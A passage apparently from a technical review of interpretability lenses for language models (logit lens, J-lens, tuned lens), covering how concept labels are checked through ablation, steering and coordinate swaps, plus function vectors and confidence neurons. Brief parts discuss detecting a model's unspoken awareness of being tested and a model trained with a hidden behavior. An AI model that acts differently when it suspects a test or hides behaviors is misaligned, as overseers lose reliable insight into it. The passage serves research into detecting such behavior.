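The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the map comes from the model and is set before anyone looks for a concept. A linear probe on hidden states of length 4,096 has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which the researcher fits to examples of the concept it should find. The logit lens has no adjustable numbers. The J-lens has nearly 17 million numbers per layer at that size, but they are all calculated without any labels. The reviewer also counts fewer degrees of freedom as an advantage of the J-lens over SAEs. If "spider" appears in a readout, it isn't because someone trained the lens to find spiders.

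This answers only part of the objection. It applies fully to the logit lens and largely to the J-lens, but less to the tuned lens, which learns from the model's predictions, and not to the pool of texts that TextSpan draws on. The researcher still chooses the layer, the position, the length of the list and the name. A fixed map can also be consistently wrong, by favoring long vectors or by misreading directions that mean something else at an earlier layer. A restricted method is less likely to produce a spurious concept, but it may also miss or misname a real one.

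Comparing labels from different methods can reveal such errors if the methods don't share them. Gurnee and colleagues compared their measure of test awareness, a J-lens score, with a natural-language autoencoder, a trained system that describes a hidden state in sentences. The autoencoder-based method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. A flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. The reviewer considers this some corroboration, but notes that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they could make the same mistake.

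A comparison with a probe was more revealing because the two methods disagreed. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with its J-lens part removed, hardly changed. Together, the results favor the label "thinking of Python". Someone who saw only the readout might have concluded that the model had mistaken the JavaScript for Python.

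Controls also matter when a word is missing. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines a model with a hidden behavior involving fish and poison. In a vector guaranteed by construction to contain this behavior, the logit lens found ten related tokens among the top 100. In a second vector, taken from neutral prompts, it found only generic assistant words. The result on the first vector supports the argument that the second lacked the content. Without this positive control, the content might have been present but undetectable with the lens. The paper counts any token that contains a search word, so a search for "fish" would also count "selfish", and someone should check the matches for such errors.

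### Checks before using a label

- Choose the layer, the position and the acceptable words before looking. Otherwise, report how many readouts you searched.
- Run the same procedure on random vectors with the covariance of real hidden states, and on real states from unrelated texts.
- Subtract the average readout, divide the scores by vector length, and see whether the label survives.
- Use prompts in which the concept appears in neither the input nor the output and does not closely resemble the answer.
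- Have someone who doesn't know the source match labels to lists, with random lists mixed in.
- Write the label on one set of prompts and test it on another, using an outcome that does not contain the label's own words.
- Compare the label with one made from activating inputs or by a probe.
- Before reporting that a concept is absent, show that the lens can find it in a vector that must contain it.

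## Testing a label by intervening on the component

A readout shows which words a hidden state points toward, but later layers may not use that information. To test whether they do, a researcher changes the state while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as expected if the label is right. On Claude models, such tests have confirmed many labels for unspoken intermediate concepts. They have also revealed labels that correctly describe what a state contains but not what the model uses it for.

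### Ablation, steering and the coordinate swap

Ablation removes a direction from the hidden state. If d is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

h − (h · d) d

If ablating d makes the answer worse, the model needed something that lay along d. This supports a claim about the component's role only if the damage is limited to tasks the label names, as when disabling CLIP's location heads made it worse at naming countries. Ablation is also imprecise because J-lens vectors overlap, so removing "spider" also removes part of "insect".

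Steering adds a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv for some strength α, and supports an output claim. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told the model that someone might have placed a thought in its activations, then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to its activations on the user's message. The model named lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to say what it had detected. It also named the injected concept in most trials with other concepts. Adding the vector therefore makes the model likely to say the word where the reply calls for it, but this doesn't show that the model uses the vector when nobody adds it.

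The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the concept to replace and of its replacement, then

c = V⁺ h

h_new = h + V (σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives the two coefficients c for which V c is closest to h, and σ swaps them. The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

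Suppose the state is (1, 0, 3), the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of the state with "ant" is 0.6, but only because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse gives one unit of "spider" and none of "ant". After the swap, the state is (0.6, 0.8, 3), which contains one unit of "ant" and no "spider". The third coordinate, which might hold grammatical information, hasn't changed. Doubling the strength of the swap would give two units of "ant" and minus one of "spider".

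The swap is the best of the three tests for a role claim because the claim predicts a particular new answer after a swap, but after ablation it predicts only that the original answer will become less likely. None of them directly tests a content claim, which also depends on which inputs produce the state. But a successful swap is indirect evidence of content, because swapping would change nothing if the two components were present in equal amounts.

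### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs and confirmed that "spider" appeared in the model's middle-layer readouts. They then swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position and let the remaining layers run. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

If the swap had only damaged the model generally, the answer would be unlikely to match the new animal's number of legs. The result isn't conclusive, though, because 6 might already have been the model's second most likely answer before the swap. Swapping in an animal with a different number of legs would test this.

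Other swaps changed the output in ways that are harder to explain as a runner-up taking over. Given a first line ending in "night", the model planned to end the second line of a couplet with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme was already affecting earlier words. In another test, the model had to give the antonym of "small" in Chinese. Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long".

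The researchers then ran the test on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. A trial succeeded if the model's top prediction became the correct answer for the replacement. The success rate was 54 percent on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for a test that requires one specific answer, but the swap still failed in at least 30 percent of trials on each model.

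### Whether the swap inserts the answer

The "ant" vector might contain a little of "6". If so, the swap would change the answer directly, even if the model had not used the animal to find it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths.

In the toy model, the effect of a swap depends on its depth. Before the MLP runs, the state contains "spider" but hardly any "eight", so swapping the animal changes the MLP's input, while swapping "eight" for "six" does almost nothing. Once the MLP has written "eight", swapping the animal is too late and only the number swap works. If the animal's vector worked only through a hidden number, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than the answer swap, so a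 hidden answer is an unlikely explanation. But in the Qwen replication, swapping the answer always worked better, so researchers need to repeat this check on each model and set of prompts.

Arithmetic gives an even clearer test. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model has to pass through 21 and 42 before it reaches 49. Swapping 42 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5 sharply raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 instead raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The inserted number was the same both times, so its vector can't have carried the answer, and later layers must have performed different operations on it. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also changed the answer to 70. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to carry out the first addition in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture.

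The researchers tested the same calculation in Opus 4.5 without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states for many prompts in which an intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts with the true value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing 21 affected the answer around layer 71 on the 0-to-100 scale, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each number reached the top of the J-lens readout at these same depths. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* considers this agreement particularly important because it rules out many ways the readout could be spurious.

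### The J-space part and the remainder

The swaps show that J-lens vectors affect reasoning, but other directions that carry the same concept might work just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues used concept vectors built from average hidden states, without the lens. The J-space part of these vectors, a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the variance. They swapped this part and the remainder separately on 90 two-step questions.

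They made the same comparison on a task in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. They took the concept vectors from the model's state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby", and the J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They counted a trial as a success if the new item was among the model's top five predictions.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-step questions | Naming an item |
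|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space amounts held fixed | 6% | 0% |

For the last row, the researchers reset the relevant J-lens amounts to their values from a normal run, so that later layers could not write the new concept into J-space. The success rate on the two-step questions then fell from 28 to 6 percent. They conclude that even the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space part. This is probably right, but the reset also keeps the old concept in J-space, and some of the drop could come from a conflict between it and the new concept in the remainder.

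In the naming experiment, the researchers sensibly rescaled all changes to the same size so that the larger part would not have more effect merely because it is larger. But the J-space part, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The result therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect for its length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. The experiment also counts the label's own word, so the two-step questions are better evidence for a role in reasoning.

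### Comparing the lenses by their effects

If J-lens vectors are closer to the directions a model computes with, intervening on them should have larger effects than intervening on logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate concept in two-step questions and measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence. Ablating J-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as ablating the others. They also used each lens's vectors to swap one intermediate concept for another, and the J-lens swaps produced the intended answer substantially more often on all three models.

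The swaps are stronger evidence than the KL divergence because a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular answer. KL divergence counts any change in the output, including damage unrelated to the concept, and the J-lens's construction favors directions with large average effects.

The best lens settings for reading differ slightly from the best settings for intervening. Ablation could have a larger effect when the lens was fitted with attention patterns held fixed, but the default lens was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts.

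The basic result doesn't depend on the J-lens. Li and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens to find the unspoken entity in a two-step question, then redirected the answer by patching along the decoded directions. Gurnee and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own. On Qwen, the reviewer's team also swapped the item the model was about to name and found a positive but weak effect.

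### One concept under many questions

If a model uses one representation of "France" for many purposes, it should respond to the same swap whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues chose four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, and wrote four questions for each category. The questions about countries included ones on the capital, language and continent. With 12 ordered pairs of original and replacement for each question, there were 192 trials.

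The swap produced the intended answer in 76 trials (40 percent) at normal strength and in 101 (53 percent) at double strength. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Swaps between months sometimes worked, but swaps between animals rarely did, so the change from spider to ant is not typical. One difference is that the prompts in these trials named the animal, whereas the spider prompt left the model to infer it.

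When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the intended answer was often further down the list. These swaps therefore seem to have moved the model toward the intended answer, but not enough to make it the top answer.

The researchers could largely predict the failures from workspace loading, their term for the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the original concept's J-lens vector in a normal run, averaged over the positions of the concept and the answer. Countries had the highest loading and numbers the lowest. Loading can be measured without an intervention, so it can help interpret a failed swap. If a concept's loading is low, the failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because there was little to exchange.

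Low loading could mean that the model handles small numbers without J-space, or that it represents them in J-space along directions that don't match the vectors for single number words. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that the intervention works for some numbers, at least in one calculation.

### Readable labels that the task does not use

A concept can be present and correctly labeled while playing no part in the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language, then set four kinds of task:

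- Explicit report: name the language of the passage.
- Flexible inference: answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it.
- Continuation: write the next part of the passage.
- Anomaly detection: say whether the passage switches to another language partway through.

The name of the passage's language appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped it for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model answered that the language was French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the answers followed the swap in nearly every trial of the two tasks that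 asked for the language or something associated with it, and hardly changed in the other two.

"Spanish" is therefore a good content label in all four tasks. A role label such as "makes the model write in Spanish" would be wrong, even though it seems natural for a state labeled "Spanish" while the model writes Spanish. The null result is informative because the same swap succeeded on the other tasks, which shows that the procedure can work. However, the researchers describe the swap as covering the tokens of the question, so if the passage kept its original contents, the model could have used those to continue it.

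A second experiment used the length of a line of text. When the model only had to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the researchers asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The same swap did not affect the line breaks, but this adds little evidence beyond the readout, because there were no numbers to swap.

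The role of a concept can also change with depth. In 63 test items, the researchers gave the model a sentence that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's J-lens vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. Ablating it in layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming when the model was asked to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when told to name something else. Ablating a different concept from the same category by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. The model apparently uses the concept in the earlier layers to avoid naming it, so a role label should specify the layers as well as the task.

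### States the model never produces

An intervention can push a hidden state outside the range that the model normally produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states for some category lie in a disc of radius r centered at the origin, including one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the second coordinate of the second state into the first gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disc. The researchers also tested three common intervention methods, including patching with average differences and replacing states with SAE reconstructions. In all three, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

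Coordinate swaps probably have the same problem. If the J-space part of "spider" accounts for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, a swap combines a small part that means "ant" with a much larger remainder that still means "spider". The model may never produce such a state on its own. Doubling the strength of the swap can even leave a negative amount of the original concept.

Grant and colleagues point out that putting the model in an unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If a change v to the activation h satisfies W v = 0 for the next weight matrix W, then W(h + v) = W h, and the computation continues as before. A change can also alter intermediate layers but leave the final output the same, which matters only for claims about those layers. An unnatural state is dangerous when it activates a pathway that normal runs don't use. This pathway may produce exactly the behavior the researcher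 predicted, or cause other changes that the test doesn't measure.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), whose work Grant and colleagues discuss, showed how such a false confirmation can arise. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is always 0 in normal runs, although the model would answer "six" if it fell below −0.5. A researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1) by replacing the spider state's component along it with the ant state's. This moves the spider state from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model answers "six". The test seems to confirm that the direction encodes the animal, but neither coordinate contributes to the model's normal answer.

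In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. The dispute is mainly about distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make interventions succeed and could therefore find such combinations. The J-lens is less exposed to the problem because its vectors aren't trained on the outcome of a swap, and a coordinate with no effect on later layers gets no weight in a derivative. But a derivative measures how strongly the output would respond to a change, even if that change never occurs. A J-lens vector can therefore include a dormant coordinate, which a swap would then activate.

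Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. When they added it to a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, the interventions remained as accurate. Researchers testing a vocabulary label could at least use the weakest change that works and compare the altered state with states from real prompts about the replacement. They could also ask the model unrelated questions to check for side effects.

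### Controls of equal size

Any sufficiently large change will disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the intervention with others of the same size. Ablating a random direction isn't an adequate comparison because it changes the hidden state too little. In a hidden state with 5,000 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/5,000 of the squared length, so removing it changes the state by only about 1.4 percent of its length. Ablating almost any meaningful direction would have a larger effect.

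Gurnee and colleagues used stricter controls when they ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position while the model described its experiences. The ablation made the descriptions detached and mechanical. The controls were changes of the same size at the same layers and positions, made using either directions from SAE features or the model's own hidden states on unrelated text. They left the amount of experiential language near normal, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

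Another useful control is to test tasks that the intervention should not affect. Under the strongest version of this kind of ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification stayed near normal. The researchers excluded the model's top ten predicted tokens from the ablation to avoid simply suppressing the answer. The results support a role for J-space as a whole in some kinds of reasoning, but they don't confirm the label of any one vector, because the ablation removes ten at a time.

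### What to conclude from a pass or a fail

A successful swap with suitable controls supports the claim that later layers respond to this direction as the label predicts, at the layers tested and on similar prompts. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of this evidence. If changing a state makes a model refuse, the state affects refusal under the tested conditions, but it may not be the refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak. An average effect also may not hold on a particular prompt. If the swap works on 70 percent of prompts, someone who wants to explain one suspicious answer should run it on the prompt that produced that answer.

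A failed test is harder to interpret, because the direction may be wrong even if the concept is right. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows this with the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained probes on 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and then swapped the amount of each probe's direction between prompts about two people. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move toward the other person's. An ordinary probe explained about 93 percent of the variation in birth years, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing, and the predictions still missed the other person's decade by 3.7 decades (root mean square). A probe trained with a penalty on large weights explained only about 75 percent of the variation but reduced the error to 2.7 decades, close to the 2.5 of a direction found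 by DAS.

The ordinary probe failed because it put large weights on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, where small accidental correlations helped it fit the data. Someone who tested only that probe might have concluded that the model doesn't use a person's birth year. Vocabulary projections don't have this fault, because they aren't fitted to birth years, but their vectors are also approximate. The reviewer expects such errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating an imprecise vector leaves part of the concept in place, and steering harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

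The model may also restore what the researcher removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* examines Ouro, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. Each pass tends to rebuild the original content, so an intervention works only if the researcher maintains it through the remaining passes. In another experiment, ablating one direction had no effect, but ablating ten did. The result also depends on the type of test. In Huginn, a second looped model, the researchers succeeded 98 percent of the time in redirecting a concept that the model had computed itself. When they injected a concept from outside, the model named it in none of 97 attempts.

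Conflicting intervention results support only a weaker label. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer's team found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When they steered away from these tokens, the model more often missed the pun and praised the egg's nutritional value. But steering at any single position did not work, and ablating the tokens had little effect. The team had also increased the steering strength until just before the text became incoherent. They think the tokens likely play a role in resolving ambiguity but can't rule out that steering partly broke the model, so "appears on ambiguous sentences" is the safer label for now.

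A failed swap counts against a role claim mainly when the same swap, at the same layers, has succeeded on another task involving the same concept. The language experiment meets this condition, but the number-word swaps do not, because they failed on every question at normal strength.

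## What the vocabulary cannot name

Some components affect a model's answer even though their readouts are meaningless or misleading. These failures look alike in a ranked list of tokens but have different causes. A vector may hold an instruction that later layers still have to carry out, a neuron may change the model's confidence but not its prediction, and a concept may have no token of its own.

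### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming the capital of whichever country the prompt mentions. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made each vector by averaging a model's hidden states at the last token of prompts with worked examples of a task, then subtracting the average for prompts without examples. Adding a multiple of this difference to the hidden state on a new prompt should make the model do the task without examples.

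The study covers 12 tasks, from antonyms and plurals to spelling a word backward, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight wordings, and Nadaf tested the vector from each wording on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across the six models. Most vectors transferred well, so they represent the task more than its wording. In the base Llama model, the plural vector was 85 percent accurate on its own wording and 89 percent on the others. The largest drop, for translation into Spanish, was from 83 to 66 percent.

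Nadaf then asked whether the logit lens could find the answers. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 percent. An answer counted as readable if, at the best layer, its first token was among the lens's top ten on more than 10 percent of prompts. The 72 combinations of task and model divide as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
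| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find cases where the answer was readable through the lens but steering failed. The opposite was more common. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, steering was 96 percent accurate and the lens 4.7 percent. Nadaf also writes that steering did at least as well as the lens in every case, but this can't be true of the three cases in which only the lens passed the threshold.

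The vectors themselves were unreadable too. Vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy, such as those for plurals and past tenses, projected to tokens like "deo", "aber" and "oman". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3 to 3.5 percent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any of the task's questions. The first-letter vector was a partial exception. In the base Llama model, about 82 percent of that vector's top tokens were single characters, though not the right ones.

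Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. To see how this might work, suppose the toy model's hidden state has a third coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores, and the MLP adds "eight" only when this coordinate is 1 and the "spider" coordinate is high. The vector (0, 0, 1) then scores zero for every word, but adding it changes the answer from "spider" to "eight". The real vectors often worked best in early layers, around 2 to 8, which left more than 20 layers to carry out the instruction.

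### How much the function-vector study shows

The comparison between steering and reading is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two columns use different measurements. The lens results come from runs without steering, and only the first token of the answer counts. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually of five tokens. After "What is the capital of France?", a model might begin with a line break, which would count against the lens but not steering.

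The results for capitals in the base Llama model suggest that this matters. Steering at layer 4 reached 88 percent accuracy (another of the study's tables gives 66.5 percent for the same task), while the lens reached 5.6 percent. The lens score came from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens output is the model's own output. Even in steered runs, the highest lens score was 7.8 percent. If those readings included the last layer, the steered model usually wrote the right capital even though the capital's first token was not among the ten most likely next tokens. At least part of the gap would then come from the scoring rather than from a hidden representation.

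Steering did make the answers readable in Mistral. For object colors, it raised the instruction-tuned model's lens score from 1.2 to 91.8 percent. Nadaf infers that function vectors write answers into readable directions in Mistral but redirect attention or MLPs in the other models. Differences in how the models begin an answer or how their tokenizers split it could produce the same contrast.

Nadaf also tried two stronger decoders. One was a reduced tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. The version by Belrose and colleagues uses a full matrix, which can also mix coordinates. The reduced lens made only 1 of 14 cases readable (this check started from 14 cases, not 10). That doesn't rule out drift in the other 13, because the reduced lens couldn't correct even the swapped coordinates in the earlier toy example of drift between layers. The one successful case rose from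 4.7 to 12.8 percent, so the count of readable cases also depends heavily on the threshold.

The other decoder was a two-layer network that Nadaf trained to predict the answer from hidden states. Because such a network can score well just by learning which answers are common, Nadaf trained a second one on shuffled answers as a control and required the first to beat it by at least 5 percentage points. The first network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it reached 91 percent at layer 38 of 42, compared with 35 percent for the control and 8 percent for the logit lens. The letter was available at that layer, but in a form that the unembedding matrix couldn't decode.

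Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three involve the colors of objects. Both networks scored above 80 percent on these because common color words are so few that ten guesses usually include the right one, so this test can't show whether the color is present. Only two cases, first letters in the base Llama and synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral, are failures of the stronger decoder, and a larger one might succeed.

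The study doesn't include the Jacobian lens, which would be a better test for a vector that acts through 20 later layers. The lens might return the name of the task, or it might fail, because an instruction to name a capital promotes "Paris" in one context and "Rome" in another, and averaging across contexts leaves little of either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier work in which function vectors were interpretable through the vocabulary, so unreadable lists may not be universal. Nadaf's results do show that an incoherent logit-lens list is not a reason to dismiss a vector as meaningless.

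### Neurons that regulate confidence

The logit lens is most reliable near the output, but some neurons in the last layer have no meaningful readout even there. They write along directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads. Singular value decomposition of this matrix makes these neurons easy to find. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) calls the space of the weakest directions the effective null space and measures how much of a neuron's value vector w lies in it:

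ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

The columns of V₀ are the weakest directions, and ρ is 1 for a neuron that writes only in those directions. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest effects through the final normalization. The last layer of LLaMA2 7B contains similar neurons.

These neurons influence the output through normalization. Suppose again that the toy model has a third coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores. For the final state (0.2, 1.0, 0), dividing by the root mean square gives "eight" a probability of 78 percent. If a neuron adds 2 to the third coordinate, no word's score changes before normalization. But the vector is now longer, so the model divides all the scores by a larger number. The probability of "eight" falls to 58 percent, while the ranking of the words stays the same.

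*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this explanation by comparing the original GPT-2 Medium with a version fine-tuned to work without normalization. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the original lowered the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions by over 3 percent but changed the prediction loss by only 0.1 percent. These neurons therefore normally make the model less certain. In the version without normalization, the same ablation changed neither quantity, as the explanation predicts.

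Some neurons lower the model's confidence by changing the normalization factor. Projecting such a neuron onto the vocabulary still gives a ranked list of words, because sorting turns even tiny differences into an order. Computing the neuron's direct effect doesn't reveal the problem either, because that calculation holds the normalization factor fixed and so removes the route by which the neuron acts. "Lowers the model's confidence" is a reasonable label for the neuron's role, but projecting the neuron onto words can't produce that label.

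### Information that stays out of the readout

A model can also use information without representing it along the direction of any word. In the earlier experiment on line lengths, numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readouts across the eleven passages that Gurnee and colleagues tested, while the model broke lines at about the right place. In one passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions when the model was asked for the length, and at more when it was asked for the first letter of that number.

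A likely reason is that the line-breaking computation uses the count only to determine when to break a line. The J-lens labels a direction by its average effect on future words, and a direction that mainly makes line breaks more likely in this kind of text need not make "forty-six" more likely. When the question requires the number, the model seems to copy the information into a second form that does correspond to number words.

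Other properties of text behave similarly. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense and removed the part that overlapped with J-lens vectors. Real past-tense sentences raised the remaining probe's output by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In another test, the model correctly continued a British-spelled passage with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions unless the question asked for it. Among SAE features, one responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation. Both are easy to describe from the inputs that activate them, but their top J-lens tokens are unrelated to those descriptions.

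The absence of a word from the readout therefore has to be weighed against the model's behavior. If the model uses a property correctly but no word for it appears in the readout, the model must represent the property in some other form.

Models sometimes fail at a task even though the information they need is present. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. With the correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3, accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Yet linear probes could decode letter counts from early and middle layers, even for words the probes were not trained on. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the last two MLP layers, which lower the score of the correct count.

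Someone who labeled one of these late components by its top tokens would miss this effect, since a suppressed token ranks near the bottom. But "suppression" may be too strong a word. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" for most words, and a late layer that always favors "1" would also put the correct answer at a disadvantage on two thirds of the prompts, without responding to the letters. The stronger claim requires evidence that the component lowers "2" more when the correct answer is 2 than when it is 3.

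### Early layers

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the first third of Sonnet 4.5 lacks nameable concepts or the J-lens can't read them. In their experiment with blended country names, when the input was an ordinary country name, the country began to appear in the lens's readout after only a few layers. For the most ambiguous blends, it appeared only around layer 38. The lens can thus read some early states, at least when they represent a word that the model has just received. Reading such a word is less informative than reading an inferred concept, because the input already contains the name.

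The R-lens recovers inferred concepts from early layers and, according to *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, returns fewer irrelevant words there. So at least some early concepts were present but unreadable to the J-lens. Nadaf's steering results support this, since vectors added at layers 2 to 8 can determine the final answer. Those layers can evidently hold directions that matter later, although adding a direction doesn't show that the model would normally produce it there.

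Many early features probably represent syntax or word fragments rather than hidden concepts, and no improvement to the lens would turn these into informative words. But when the lens gives noisy output from an early layer, a user should record "no readable concept found" rather than "no concept".

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps as text. Latent reasoning models instead feed a hidden vector back in as the next input. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found that vocabulary projection can often make these vectors readable, even though such models would seem to be the hardest case for it.

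Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two methods, Coconut and CODI, applied to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model produces six hidden reasoning vectors before it answers. They first stopped the reasoning early to see whether the model needed it. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no reasoning vectors. Earlier work had suggested that Coconut uses these vectors to search many paths in parallel. The new result shows that the vectors aren't necessary for the answer, though it doesn't exclude a search while the model reads the question. A plausible label for one of the vectors would therefore be little evidence of how the model solved the puzzle.

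On grade-school arithmetic, the models did need the vectors. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the projections of Coconut's successive vectors, the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and then the answer, 70, ranked at or near the top. To find such traces automatically, the researchers worked backward from the final answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. They found a complete correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and less often when the answer was wrong.

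Some of these matches could be coincidences, because the search covers ten tokens at each position and the problems have a median of five acceptable solutions. A second method reduces this concern. The researchers generated candidate steps, changed the prompt, and checked whether the projections changed as those steps predicted. This produced a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

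The success is also less surprising given that the reasoning vectors come from the final layer, where vocabulary projection is most reliable, and that both training methods use written solutions. A model trained without written steps, or one that passes on states from a middle layer, might be much harder to read. The top ten tokens can also leave out much of the probability. For three of the four models, they covered at least 90 percent of it on a typical problem, but for CODI with Llama, reaching 90 percent took the top 5,000.

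### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for "photosynthesis" or "prompt injection", which each span several tokens. At best, the readout contains pieces such as "phot", or "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries. More abstract concepts may be spread over so many tokens that none stands out.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the problem on 126 questions whose unspoken intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The J-lens often placed single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. Swaps along J-lens vectors also became much less successful for longer concepts.

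Their first remedy, the template lens, builds a vector for a whole word from its typical contexts. Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word w and stop just before it. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages and compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average over all words, Σ describes how the hidden states vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. Suppose the average for "photosynthesis" differs from the overall average by 5 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and that the variances are 100 and 1. Ignoring λ, the template is (0.05, 1), because a difference of 5 is small for a coordinate that typically varies by 10. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, but if they were, the template would point in roughly the same direction as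 a J-lens vector for the whole word.

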